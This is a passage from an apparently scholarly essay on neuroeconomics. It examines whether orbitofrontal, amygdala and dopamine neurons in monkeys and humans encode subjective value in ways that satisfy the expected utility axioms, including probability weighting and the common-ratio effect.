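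An as-if theorist claims much less. Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had mastered geometry. Showing that the player can't do geometry wouldn't refute Friedman. But Glimcher's thesis is false if brains contain no subjective values, or if they contain them but choose by some other means. The thesis also covers choices that the theorem leaves out because they are too inconsistent for any utility function to represent. Wu and Glimcher expect subjective values to match even these choices, apart from random variation. The shopper whose firing rates changed when the shop added cherries would fit the thesis but violate the weak axiom.

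Wu and Glimcher describe two networks of brain regions involved in choice. A valuation network, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, learns and stores how much things are worth. A choice network compares the available options. Most of what neuroscientists know about the choice network comes from monkeys that choose by moving their eyes. Cells for the competing movements become more active until one group pushes activity in the superior colliculus past a fixed threshold, and the eyes move.

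### An exchange rate between juices

Testing whether a neuron encodes value requires a measure of value to compare with its firing. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School got one by letting monkeys trade off one juice against another. They found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that, according to Harvard University's *Attention shoppers* (2006), assign values to different goods "on a common value scale".

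On each trial a monkey chooses between some amount of one juice and some amount of another. Call the juice it prefers A and the other B. Offered a drop of each, it takes A, but if the experimenter keeps adding drops of B it eventually switches. The switch is gradual, because monkeys' choices vary as people's do, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to them. In later experiments from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory the curve is

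P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A)),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero. At that point the ratio of B to A is

ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁).

If a₀ = −2.2 and a₁ = 2, then ρ is 3, and the monkey treats one drop of A as worth three drops of B. The number a₁ gives the steepness of the curve, and a monkey with a shallow curve makes more variable choices.

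The researcher can now price every offer in drops of B. With ρ = 3, the prices on three possible trials look like this:

| Offer | Monkey usually takes | Value of A on offer | Value of B on offer | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 drops of A or 5 of B | A | 6 | 5 | 6 | A |

Assigning two drops of A a value of 6 assumes that twice as much juice is worth twice as much to the monkey. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) states this assumption explicitly.

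Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared each neuron's firing with many variables, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values. Three variables explained the activity best, each encoded by a different kind of cell. Offer-value cells track the value of one juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. Chosen-value cells track the value of whichever option the monkey chooses. Chosen-juice cells fire at one level when the monkey chooses juice A and at another when it chooses juice B, regardless of the amount.

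The chosen-value cells are the best evidence for a common currency. On the last two trials in the table, the monkey gets six drops of B or two drops of A. A cell that measured the amount of liquid would respond very differently on these trials, but a chosen-value cell responds equally. Offer-value cells are more ambiguous, because the value of a juice rises and falls with its amount within a session, so a cell that measured only the amount of A would look the same. Experiments on hunger and thirst help separate value from amount. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes recordings in which orbitofrontal cells responded to an odour associated with a particular juice, but responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice.

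Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review other studies in which orbitofrontal neurons responded to the amount of juice, its probability, the delay before it arrived and the effort of getting it. In one, by Karli Watson and Michael Platt, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' activity tracked the value that this trade implied. Recordings from rats fit the theory less well, because one group of cells responded to the amount of food and another to the delay before it arrived.

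### The same regions in people

In people, the evidence comes mostly from fMRI. A 2013 meta-analysis by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable pooled the brain locations where earlier studies had found activity related to subjective value. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, uses it and other imaging work to identify two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies on the lower middle surface of the frontal lobes. Both regions respond to food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods and social rewards, and they respond more strongly to more valuable things. Their activity also predicts how people trade some of these goods against one another.

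A meta-analysis of this kind protects well against a fluke in one laboratory. It can show that studies of different goods find activity in the same place, but not that the same neurons respond to all of them. Separate populations of neurons for food and money would look like a single population on a scan if they lay side by side. The finding that activity predicts rates of exchange is therefore stronger evidence than the overlap.

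The human and monkey results also don't match exactly. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that imaging studies tend to find value signals nearer the midline than single-cell studies do, in regions that have few connections with the central orbitofrontal cortex. The two species' brains may not correspond well there. fMRI also loses signal in the central region, and the medial region responds to bodily arousal, which valuable things tend to cause.

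### Changing choices with an electric current

In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys in the juice task to test whether the value cells help to produce choices. They needed an indirect method because cells for different juices lie mixed together, so they couldn't stimulate only the cells for apple juice and see whether the monkey took more of it.

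In one experiment the two offers appeared one after the other. Across 29 sessions, a current of at least 100 microamps during the first offer pushed choices towards the second. Across 25 other sessions, applying the current during the second offer pushed choices towards the first and made them more variable. The researchers concluded that the current disrupted the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen. But a current that made it hard for the monkey to process what it saw might have a similar effect.

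Their other experiment relies on range adaptation, in which an offer-value cell adjusts its sensitivity so that its firing covers the range of values offered in the session. Suppose each group of cells can vary its rate by 50 pulses per second. If the offers of juice A run from 0 to 4 units of value, each unit changes the A cells' rate by 12.5 pulses per second. If the offers of juice B run from 0 to 10, each unit changes the B cells' rate by only 5. A weak current that adds 5 pulses per second to both groups is then equivalent to raising the value of A by 0.4 units and the value of B by 1 unit, so the monkey should take B more often. In general, the current should shift choices toward the juice with the wider range of values.

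The team tested this prediction with a current of 50 microamps in 97 sessions. It held in both monkeys, with a correlation of at least 0.34 between the difference in ranges and the shift in choices. This is the best evidence so far for the causal part of Glimcher's thesis, because confusion or distraction would not explain a shift towards the juice with the wider range. This reasoning depends on the current reaching roughly equal numbers of A cells and B cells.

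Where the brain compares the values is less certain. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps, in the version with successive offers. Stimulation during the second offer (42 sessions) made choices more variable without changing the exchange rate between the juices, while stimulation during the first (49 sessions) did not make them more variable. The monkeys were no slower and made no more errors. Since they could compare the juices only after seeing both, the researchers concluded that the current had disrupted the comparison. In their earlier work, however, this effect had appeared at 125 microamps but not at 25 or 50, so it does not simply grow with the current.

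Researchers can also silence the region. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) trained mice to choose between plain and sugared water, with odours indicating the amounts. On average, the mice treated one unit of the drink they preferred as worth about 2.4 units of the other. They then used light to silence the corresponding brain area in seven mice. This ratio varied erratically from session to session, and choices became more variable. The same light had no effect on three mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for silencing. An earlier experiment found that silencing this area in rats did not disrupt such choices, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

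Evidence from people with brain damage is harder to interpret. Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that patients with orbitofrontal damage made intransitive choices between foods more often than healthy people did. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this to show that the damage had disrupted the ability to compute or compare values at all. But someone who chose at random between each pair of three foods would be intransitive a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are intransitive. A patient whose values were intact but whose comparisons had become noisier would therefore also make more intransitive choices.

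### Whether value belongs to goods or to movements

A utility function assigns the same number to a peach however the chooser gets it. The brain might instead assign a value to each movement, such as reaching left or right, and have no single value for the peach.

Padoa-Schioppa argues that the brain values and compares the goods themselves, and only then works out which movement will obtain the chosen one. His main evidence is that orbitofrontal cells respond the same way whether a juice appears on the left or on the right. Glimcher and Michael Shadlen put more weight on the lateral intraparietal area, where neurons respond to the value of what a particular eye movement would bring. Both kinds of cell exist, and Wu and Glimcher's model can accommodate both. The two sides disagree mainly about where the comparison takes place, and the 2022 stimulation experiment favours the orbitofrontal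 cortex without ruling out a further comparison elsewhere.

The distinction between goods and movements is less clear than it sounds. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* describes recordings from 786 orbitofrontal neurons in two monkeys while the juices came with either a high or a low action cost. Location again made little difference to most responses. Some neurons encoded the value of a particular juice, but others encoded the value of whichever option had the high action cost, or of whichever had the low one. In Kuwabara's mice, the cells' activity followed the value of the offer on one side of the head, regardless of which drink it was.

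Decision theory can accommodate any of these results, because a theorist may count "a peach within reach" and "a peach at the top of a ladder" as different options. But the results do limit what a neuroeconomist can claim to have found. If one cell ties value to a juice, another to a cost and a third to a side, then a researcher has to assemble the utility of the peach from several signals rather than read it from one.

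### From a firing rate to a utility scale

A firing rate has a true zero and a fixed unit, but a researcher deriving a utility scale from it has to decide which neurons to use, when to measure them and how to convert the result. If utility inherited the rate's zero and unit, economists could say how much more someone wants one thing than another without asking her to gamble. Wu and Glimcher don't claim that it does.

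None of these decisions is obvious. The orbitofrontal cortex contains cells that fire more as value rises, cells that fire less, and a majority that show no relation to value, so averaging over all of them could cancel out the signal. The study of action costs divided each trial into nine time windows and treated one neuron in one window as a separate response, which gave 7,074 candidate responses from 786 neurons. It is also unclear which firing rate should count as zero. Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between a reward and what the animal expected. They fire at a baseline rate when the reward is as expected and below it when the reward fails to arrive, so a difference of zero corresponds to a firing rate well above zero.

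Because of range adaptation, a firing rate indicates a value only in combination with the range. In the example above, an offer worth 2 units would add 25 pulses per second when values run from 0 to 4, but only 10 when they run from 0 to 10. Yet *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) reports that changing the range does not change which juice monkeys prefer, so some later stage must correct for the adaptation. *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) reports that the cells adjust only part of the way, so a researcher can't correct the rates simply by dividing by the range.

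Padoa-Schioppa and Cai nevertheless think the cells carry a cardinal measure, because within each session their firing rises in a straight line with value. But those values rest on the assumption that twice as much juice is worth twice as much, so the straight line shows only that firing is proportional to the amount of juice. If a second drop adds less utility than the first, the same firing rates plotted against utility would form a curve.

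The rule "take the highest" does not settle how firing rates convert to utility either. Suppose three options produce firing rates of 10, 20 and 40. Any conversion that preserves their order, such as squaring them or taking logarithms, leaves the same option highest. The conversion matters when the chooser must compare the middle option for certain with an even chance of the other two. If utility equals the firing rate, the gamble averages 25 and she prefers it to the certain 20. If utility is the logarithm of the rate, she is indifferent. If utility is more concave than the logarithm, she prefers the certain option. Only her choices between gambles can show which conversion is hers. The next section describes attempts to test neurons in this way.

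So far, neuroscientists have derived the scale of utility from choices and then found neurons whose activity fits it. But if the activity of the same neurons, measured in the same time window and converted to utility in the same way, predicted choices between gambles in one task after another, researchers could eventually measure that activity first and use it to predict the choices.

### Choosing without values

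In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but deny that it does so by default. By "value" they mean a single cardinal number for each item, on a scale common to all items. They argue that people can make most choices without such numbers.

People rarely need to compute a value for each option to choose between an orange and a car. Someone who is very thirsty takes the orange, and someone who has to get across town takes the car. When options are close, a shortcut is often enough. With the priority heuristic, for example, a person compares gambles on one feature at a time and stops at the first feature with a large enough difference. Hayden and Niv report that this heuristic reproduces many of the patterns that led psychologists to prospect theory. People looking for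 a flat tend to compare all the rents and then all the locations, whereas we would expect someone computing a total value for each flat to study one flat at a time.

Learning doesn't require a value for each option either. In the actor-critic model, which some neuroscientists think describes the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, a "critic" estimates how good the current situation is and an "actor" holds a tendency to perform each action. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the tendency to repeat it grows. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always chooses the third action, which is optimal because no action pays more than 3 drops. But nobody could tell from these tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or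 that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Subjects learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to pick the one from the losing pair, even though it sometimes lost money and the other sometimes won money. That makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" instead of what each option was worth.

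Hayden and Niv also doubt that the recordings show what neuroeconomists say they show. Besides raising the usual concerns about attention and movement, they suggest that some cells may simply recognise particular pictures. If a cell responds to three pictures at different levels that are unrelated to their value, those levels can fall in six orders, and in two of them the response rises or falls steadily with value. A third of such cells would therefore look like value cells by chance. This is a fair objection to experiments with three or four options, but a weaker one to the juice experiments, which vary the amounts more widely. With five amounts of a juice, the chance is 2 in 120.

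Their objection about timing is stronger. A value used in a comparison should be present before the comparison happens, but in many recordings the response to the second of two options already reflects the difference between them. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) describes many orbitofrontal neurons of this kind. Such cells could reflect the result of a comparison. Padoa-Schioppa's offer-value cells seem different, and a later section examines whether they really ignore the alternatives.

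### A reply, and what it gives up

Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, defends the common currency by distinguishing several things that the phrase can mean.

Sripada first argues that a common currency can operate while someone learns even if it is absent when she decides. An actor-critic system may not use values when it acts, but it acquired its tendencies by adding up rewards of different kinds, such as food and safety, and strengthening whatever led to a higher total. That total puts unlike things on a single scale. Sripada also argues that the finished policy carries information about value because it picks out the best actions. This second argument fails by his own definition. He defines a common currency as something that represents how much better one option is than another, and the tendencies 0, 0, 1 and 0 show only which option is best.

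Sripada next distinguishes between valuing options and valuing the systems used to choose between them. Suppose a planning system rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system favors B without rating either. These outputs can't be compared, but the brain could still judge which system is better to follow, based on how accurate, fast and demanding each has been. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people rely more on planning when the stakes are higher, but only in tasks where planning improves their results. A crude rule such as "think harder when there is more money" would not produce this pattern. Sripada treats heuristics similarly. He concedes that someone who uses a heuristic doesn't choose among the options by their overall value, but thinks she may have chosen the heuristic by its value.

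His last distinction is between axiomatic and mechanistic value. In expected utility theory, value is a number that represents preferences, and it exists only if they satisfy the axioms. In neuroeconomics, value is a quantity in the brain that produces preferences. If attention and noise affect how the brain computes it, the resulting preferences can violate the axioms. Inconsistent choices therefore refute the axiomatic theory as a description of how people choose, but they don't refute the mechanistic theory.

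Sripada also argues that it is hard to see how the brain could manage without a common scale, since it would need a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods. For 100 goods that makes 4,950 rates, all of which might need updating when one good changes, whereas a common scale needs only 100 values. This is a good reason to expect evolution to have found such a scale, but it is much weaker evidence that a person uses it when she buys lunch, since a shortcut takes even less computation.

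The reply refutes the claim that value plays no part in habits and heuristics, but it defends a weaker thesis than Glimcher's. Glimcher proposed that the brain holds a value for each option at the moment of choice and picks the option with the highest. A commuter who buys coffee every morning out of habit may have learned to do so because coffee was rewarding, and her brain may trust the habit because it has served her well. But neither would show that an economist could find separate utilities for coffee and tea in her brain as she orders. Sripada himself says that the evidence on how people select strategies is not decisive, and that the theory could be true of some kinds of choice and false of others.

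The stimulation experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that orbitofrontal value signals are mere by-products. But the monkeys in them made hundreds of choices per session between two juices in clearly marked amounts, the kind of task most likely to call for a common scale. Hayden and Niv can therefore accept the result and still deny that people use such a scale in a supermarket.

They propose a stricter test. Two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce the same response as a third picture that promises 0.2 ml. A cell that only recognised pictures would fail, but one that responded to the volume of juice would pass, so the test also needs a second juice to separate value from volume. Even then, it would show only that equally good offers produce equal responses, which is also true of an ordinal scale. To establish a cardinal scale,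 researchers would have to show that equal differences in response correspond to equal differences in value.

Hayden and Niv think researchers cannot determine whether orbitofrontal activity follows value or preference. Directing people's attention to an item can make them prefer it without changing what it is worth, and orbitofrontal activity changes too. The activity may therefore follow preference, but testing this would require a measure of value that doesn't depend on preference, and there is none. They call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers*, argue that researchers can use neurons themselves to avoid this circularity. A researcher might, for example, identify offer-value cells in a simple task and then see whether their activity changes when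 a different task biases the choices.

The problem is serious for anyone who hopes to find, beneath a person's preferences, what things are really worth to her, but it is less serious for Glimcher's thesis. The utility function in decision theory represents only preferences, so a signal that always tracked preferences and helped to produce them would be enough for the thesis.

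## Testing the expected utility axioms on neurons

A neuron's firing rate can correlate with value without matching the animal's preferences. Suppose a cell responds only to apple juice. Across hundreds of mixtures of apple and grape juice, it will tend to fire more for those the monkey prefers, because they usually contain more apple juice. But it will respond equally to two mixtures with the same amount of apple juice, even if one has far more grape juice and the monkey always chooses it. Researchers testing the axioms look for such mismatches. They use the monkey's choices to identify which options it values equally and which it prefers, then check whether the neuron fires equally for options of equal value and differently when one is preferred.

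### Trading one juice for another

An indifference curve joins bundles of goods that a chooser likes equally. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, mapped such curves for two monkeys that chose between bundles of two drinks. One monkey, for example, was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape. The team fitted 30 curves to 545 such indifference points.

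A neuron that follows the curves should respond equally to every bundle on one curve and more strongly to bundles on a higher curve, even when the better bundle contains less of one juice. Some neurons do the reverse and fire less for better bundles. Many of the curves were bowed, so that a monkey preferred a mixture to either of two more lopsided bundles on a straight line through it. The team shows a neuron that responded equally to the two lopsided bundles and more to the mixture, which a cell that merely added up the two juices at a fixed exchange rate could not do.

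Of 694 orbitofrontal neurons, 441 responded to the task. When the monkeys chose between a bundle and nothing, 139 of the 325 neurons tested (43 per cent) followed the curves, and 68 failed because their firing also changed along a curve. When both options contained juice, 152 of 391 followed the curves and 57 failed. Many of the others responded to only one of the two juices.

"Followed the curves" partly means that the team found no significant difference between bundles on the same curve, and a noisy neuron can pass that test because its differences are hard to detect. It is also partly circular to select neurons in this way and then show that, as a group, they match the monkeys' curves. A check with a computer classifier is more convincing. Using the selected neurons' activity, the classifier distinguished bundles on different curves with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but it did no better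 than chance with bundles on the same curve. With unselected neurons, it was less accurate for bundles on different curves and still at chance for bundles on the same curve.

Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also tested a version of the weak axiom, which requires the best of three bundles to remain the best when one of the others is removed. The monkeys' choices satisfied it. Of 56 neurons, 30 responded more to the best bundle both with and without the third bundle. Removing the third bundle did not detectably change the response to the best bundle in 16 of these neurons, but did in the other 14.

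### Trading amount for probability

*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) found that monkeys' choices satisfy continuity, the axiom that guarantees a point of indifference like the one between Bangkok and the 3/4 gamble. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) then tested the axiom on amygdala neurons in two monkeys.

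If a monkey is indifferent between 0.4 ml of juice for certain and a 55 per cent chance of 0.6 ml, a neuron that encodes the juice's value to this monkey should respond equally to both. A neuron that encodes the average amount of juice would respond equally when the chance is 67 per cent. Both monkeys liked risk in this way, so the experimenters could tell the two kinds of neuron apart.

A neuron satisfies the continuity axiom almost automatically. If its firing rises smoothly with the probability of a large reward, from below its response to the sure reward to above it, the two responses must be equal at some probability. Grabenhorst and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the axiom would not by itself show that the cells encode subjective value. They therefore tested whether the responses were equal at the probability that made the monkey indifferent between the gamble and the sure reward.

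The researchers first recorded 156 neurons while the monkeys saw a cue for probability and then a cue for amount, with no choice to make. Only 10 neurons responded to both cues, while 27 responded to probability alone and 39 to amount alone. On average, the probability cells responded less to a gamble than the amount cells did to a sure reward when the monkey preferred the sure reward, equally when it was indifferent, and more when it preferred the gamble. This is weaker evidence than a match within one cell, because it compares two groups of cells after putting their firing on a common scale.

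The team found such matches in recordings from a task with real choices. Of 233 neurons, 28 responded to both probability and amount when the first option appeared. In 16 of these, the neuron's indifference point rose and fell with the monkey's as the options changed. Across 170 comparisons, the average difference between the two was less than 0.01 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, but the standard deviation was 0.29. An individual neuron's indifference point was therefore often far above or below the monkey's. If the amygdala encodes an accurate value for a gamble, that value is probably an average over many cells.

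### How people and monkeys break independence

Consider a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and then a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Many people take the certain 3,000 but then prefer the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Yet the later choice is the earlier one with both probabilities cut to a quarter. This amounts to mixing each option with a three-quarters chance of nothing, so the independence axiom requires the same preference both times. If we set u(0) = 0, the two answers imply

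u(3,000) > 0.8 · u(4,000)
0.25 · u(3,000) < 0.2 · u(4,000).

Multiplying the lower line by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 · u(4,000), which contradicts the upper line, so no utility function can fit both choices. This pattern, called the common-ratio effect, belongs to a family of paradoxes that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

Prospect theory avoids the contradiction by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p), where w(1) = 1. The two choices then require

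w(0.8) < u(3,000)/u(4,000) < w(0.2)/w(0.25).

Without weighting, both outer terms are 0.8, so no value can lie between them. But if w(0.8) = 0.61, w(0.25) = 0.29 and w(0.2) = 0.26, and utility is proportional to money, the condition becomes 0.61 < 0.75 < 0.90, which is true. These weights are higher than the probabilities when the probabilities are small and lower when they are large, which gives an inverse S on a graph. Most human studies find this shape on average.

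Random variation in choice can look like the effect. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility apart from logit noise, and the certain 3,000 has an expected utility 1.2 units higher than the alternative. She chooses it 77 per cent of the time. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference to a quarter, or 0.3 units, so she chooses the 3,000 option only 57 per cent of the time. An experimenter who compared the percentages would wrongly conclude that she had violated the axiom.

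Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recommend counting a violation only when the majority choice flips between the paired choices. By this standard, 41 per cent of 143 published experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. An earlier survey of the same experiments used a looser standard and found the effect in 78 per cent. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value gambles rather than choose between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that valuations can mislead too. But when they applied their own test to McGranaghan's data, the effect and its reverse each appeared 10 per cent of the time. The effect seems real but largely confined to the kinds of gamble researchers have usually chosen.

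Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, tested the independence axiom in three monkeys, using gambles over 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml of juice or water. Each monkey faced 36 versions of the test. The majority choice flipped in only 9 of the 108 cases. Eight of these flips came from one monkey, all in the opposite direction to that usually seen in humans.

Smaller changes in how often the monkeys chose each option were much more common, occurring in 50 of the 108 tests. Noise could explain some of them. But in half the tests, the researchers moved the same amount of probability from the middle reward to no reward in both options. This leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged, so noise of the kind just described should not change how often the monkeys chose each option. Their choices still changed in 22 of these 54 tests.

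A model with probability weights fitted all three monkeys' choices better than expected utility did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. On the team's index of fit, where lower is better, a model that used only average amounts of juice scored 204 for one monkey, expected utility scored 150, and the model with weights scored 141. In all three monkeys, most of the improvement came from adding utility and a little more from adding the weights. The weights followed an S-shaped curve, whereas most human studies find an inverse S. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues reported only behaviour and left the neural side of these violations to later work.

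### Looking for probability weights in neurons

The most direct search for the weights is by Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022), in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*. They recorded 686 neurons in two monkeys that looked at pie charts of 100 lotteries, covering every combination of ten amounts and ten probabilities. The monkeys did not choose during the recordings. In 164 neurons, firing either rose with both amount and probability or fell with both. The team fitted several formulas to these neurons, including

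firing rate = b + g · w(p) · u(m),

where m is the amount of juice, b is a baseline and g sets how strongly the cell responds. In expected utility, w(p) is simply p. Prospect theory fitted better in three of the four regions: the upper and lower parts of the striatum and the central orbitofrontal cortex. No formula was clearly best in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, where only 17 neurons qualified.

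Different neurons had different weighting curves. About half of the responses fitted an S-shaped curve, and another large group fitted a curve that exaggerated most probabilities. When the team combined all the groups in a simulated network, its choices resembled the monkeys' choices. In separate choice sessions, both monkeys had treated a 50 per cent chance roughly as if it were 70 per cent.

These results support the general idea of probability weighting, but not the human version. The curve fitted to one monkey's choices gives w(0.8) = 0.94 and w(0.2)/w(0.25) = 0.80. The common-ratio effect would require a number both above 0.94 and below 0.80, which is impossible, so this monkey could show only the reverse effect. The same is true of the other monkey's curve. In people, some fMRI studies have found that activity in the striatum varies nonlinearly with probability, while others have found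 a linear relationship.

The exact shape of the weighting curve also depends on how firing rates convert to value. Squaring w(p) · u(m) preserves the ranking of lotteries but squares both parts, so taking value to be the square of the firing rate would give different weights for the same neurons. But no power of this kind would make the fitted curves straight, so the neurons' departure from expected utility doesn't depend on the conversion.

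Other neurons respond to the spread of a gamble's possible rewards, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory needs to represent. In *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, O'Neill and Schultz (2015) describe showing monkeys gambles with even odds and the same average reward but different spreads. Of 126 neurons, 16 responded to the spread and 42 to value, with only 7 responding to both. Expected utility explains a taste for risk by the curvature of the utility function, whereas mean–variance models, which are common in finance, treat the spread as a separate ingredient of value. The recordings fit mean–variance models but do not show that the monkeys chose that way, since a brain could also use a risk signal for learning or attention.

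### Dopamine and the curvature of utility

A person's choices between gambles fix the shape of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, so comparing a neural signal with that shape is a stricter test than comparing it with a ranking. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) reports such a test on two monkeys.

They began by measuring each monkey's utility for juice. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a certain 0.76 ml and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. Setting u(0.1) = 0 and u(1.2) = 1 gives u(0.76) = 0.5. They then offered an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and repeated the procedure until they had a curve. Both monkeys' curves were shallow for small amounts, steep in the middle and shallow again for large amounts. The curves also predicted how the monkeys valued 12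 new gambles.

The team then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles. These neurons respond to prediction errors (reward minus expectation). Each gamble had even odds: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml of juice. The better outcome always beat the average by 0.15 ml, so neurons that tracked the amount of extra juice should have responded equally to all three wins, but the response to winning the middle gamble was about twice as large as the others. The utility curve is steepest in that range, so the same 0.15 ml adds the most utility.

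In another 37 neurons, the response to unexpected juice rose with the amount of juice in nearly the same way as utility did. The correlations, 0.94 and 0.97, are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two steadily rising curves correlate strongly. The three gambles are better evidence because they separate utility from quantity.

Economists usually treat diminishing marginal utility (a concave utility function) as an as-if explanation of why people avoid risk. Stauffer and colleagues think they have found its biological counterpart. Their result partly solves the problem of converting firing rates to utility, because the size of the dopamine response matched differences on a utility scale derived from choices. But the match held only for good surprises. When the monkeys got the worse outcome, the population's response had no significant relation to the utility lost, perhaps because these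 neurons already fire slowly and have little room to slow down.

The utility curve is also accurate only if the monkeys gave a 50 per cent chance a weight of 0.5. If they gave it a weight of about 0.7, as Imaizumi's monkeys did, the amount assigned a utility of 0.5 would really have a utility of about 0.7. This error would distort the curve, but would not by itself make it shallow at both ends.

### Axioms for the signal itself

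The experiments so far compare neural activity with choices. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, instead treat the dopamine signal as the data and ask what conditions it must meet if it encodes a prediction error. They do this for the same reason Samuelson started from choices. Nobody can observe "reward" or "expectation" directly, and a researcher who can assume any values for them can make many different signals look like a prediction error.

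Suppose the signal depends on the prize someone receives and the lottery it came from, rising with the reward from the prize and falling with the reward she expected. Three conditions follow, whatever the rewards and expectations are:

1. If winning $10 produces a larger signal than winning $5 from one lottery, it must do so from every lottery that offers both.
2. If $5 produces a larger signal when it comes from lottery P than from lottery Q, then any other prize that both offer must do so too, because P must have been the less promising lottery.
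3. A prize that she fully expected must always produce the same signal, whether it is $5 or $10, because there is no error.

If measured activity breaks any of these conditions, no choice of numbers for reward and expectation can make the theory fit. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (2008), Caplin and Dean contrast this with the usual practice of fitting a detailed formula. When a formula fails, its defenders can always hope that a slightly different one will work. A failed axiom also shows where the theory went wrong, and Caplin and Dean point out in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* that this helps in finding a replacement.

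*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* used fMRI to test the conditions in people. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied them, but activity in the anterior insula did not, so it can't be a prediction error of any kind. The test can therefore rule out regions, which a search for correlations often fails to do.

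A signal can pass the test without measuring utility. "Reward" here means only whatever ranks prizes as the signal does, just as utility in Samuelson's tradition means whatever ranks options as choices do. The signal in someone's striatum could satisfy all three conditions and still rank a cigarette above an apple when she would choose the apple. The conditions also do not require expected reward to be a probability-weighted average, so a signal could satisfy them and still violate independence.

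### What neurons add to behaviour

The monkeys' choices had already satisfied continuity and followed indifference curves before anyone compared them with neurons. Finding neurons that do the same supports Glimcher's thesis that choices come from values in the brain, but it adds no evidence that these axioms describe choice. If no orbitofrontal neuron had reflected the monkeys' smooth trade-offs between juices, their choices would probably have come from somewhere else.

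A neuron that violates an axiom is not evidence against the axiom if behaviour complies with it. For example, a neuron that responds only to blackcurrant juice does not respond to the other juice in a bundle. But when Pastor-Bernier and colleagues pooled the neurons that responded to one juice or the other, their combined activity roughly followed the monkeys' indifference curves.

Neurons could be more informative where behaviour violates an axiom, because several theories can explain the same violation and neural data could help tell them apart. A person might break independence because she weights probabilities, or because she compares gambles one feature at a time. Imaizumi and colleagues found that neurons responded nonlinearly to probability when a monkey was looking at a single lottery, with nothing to compare it to. This favours weighting over comparison, though the monkey might have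 misperceived the pie chart that displayed the lottery. The evidence would be stronger if the weights measured from these neurons predicted which tests of independence a monkey would fail.

Each of these experiments samples a limited set of options, as a choice experiment does. So none of them provides the kind of neural support for an axiom that Bernheim described, in which the brain's wiring guarantees that choices will satisfy the axiom.

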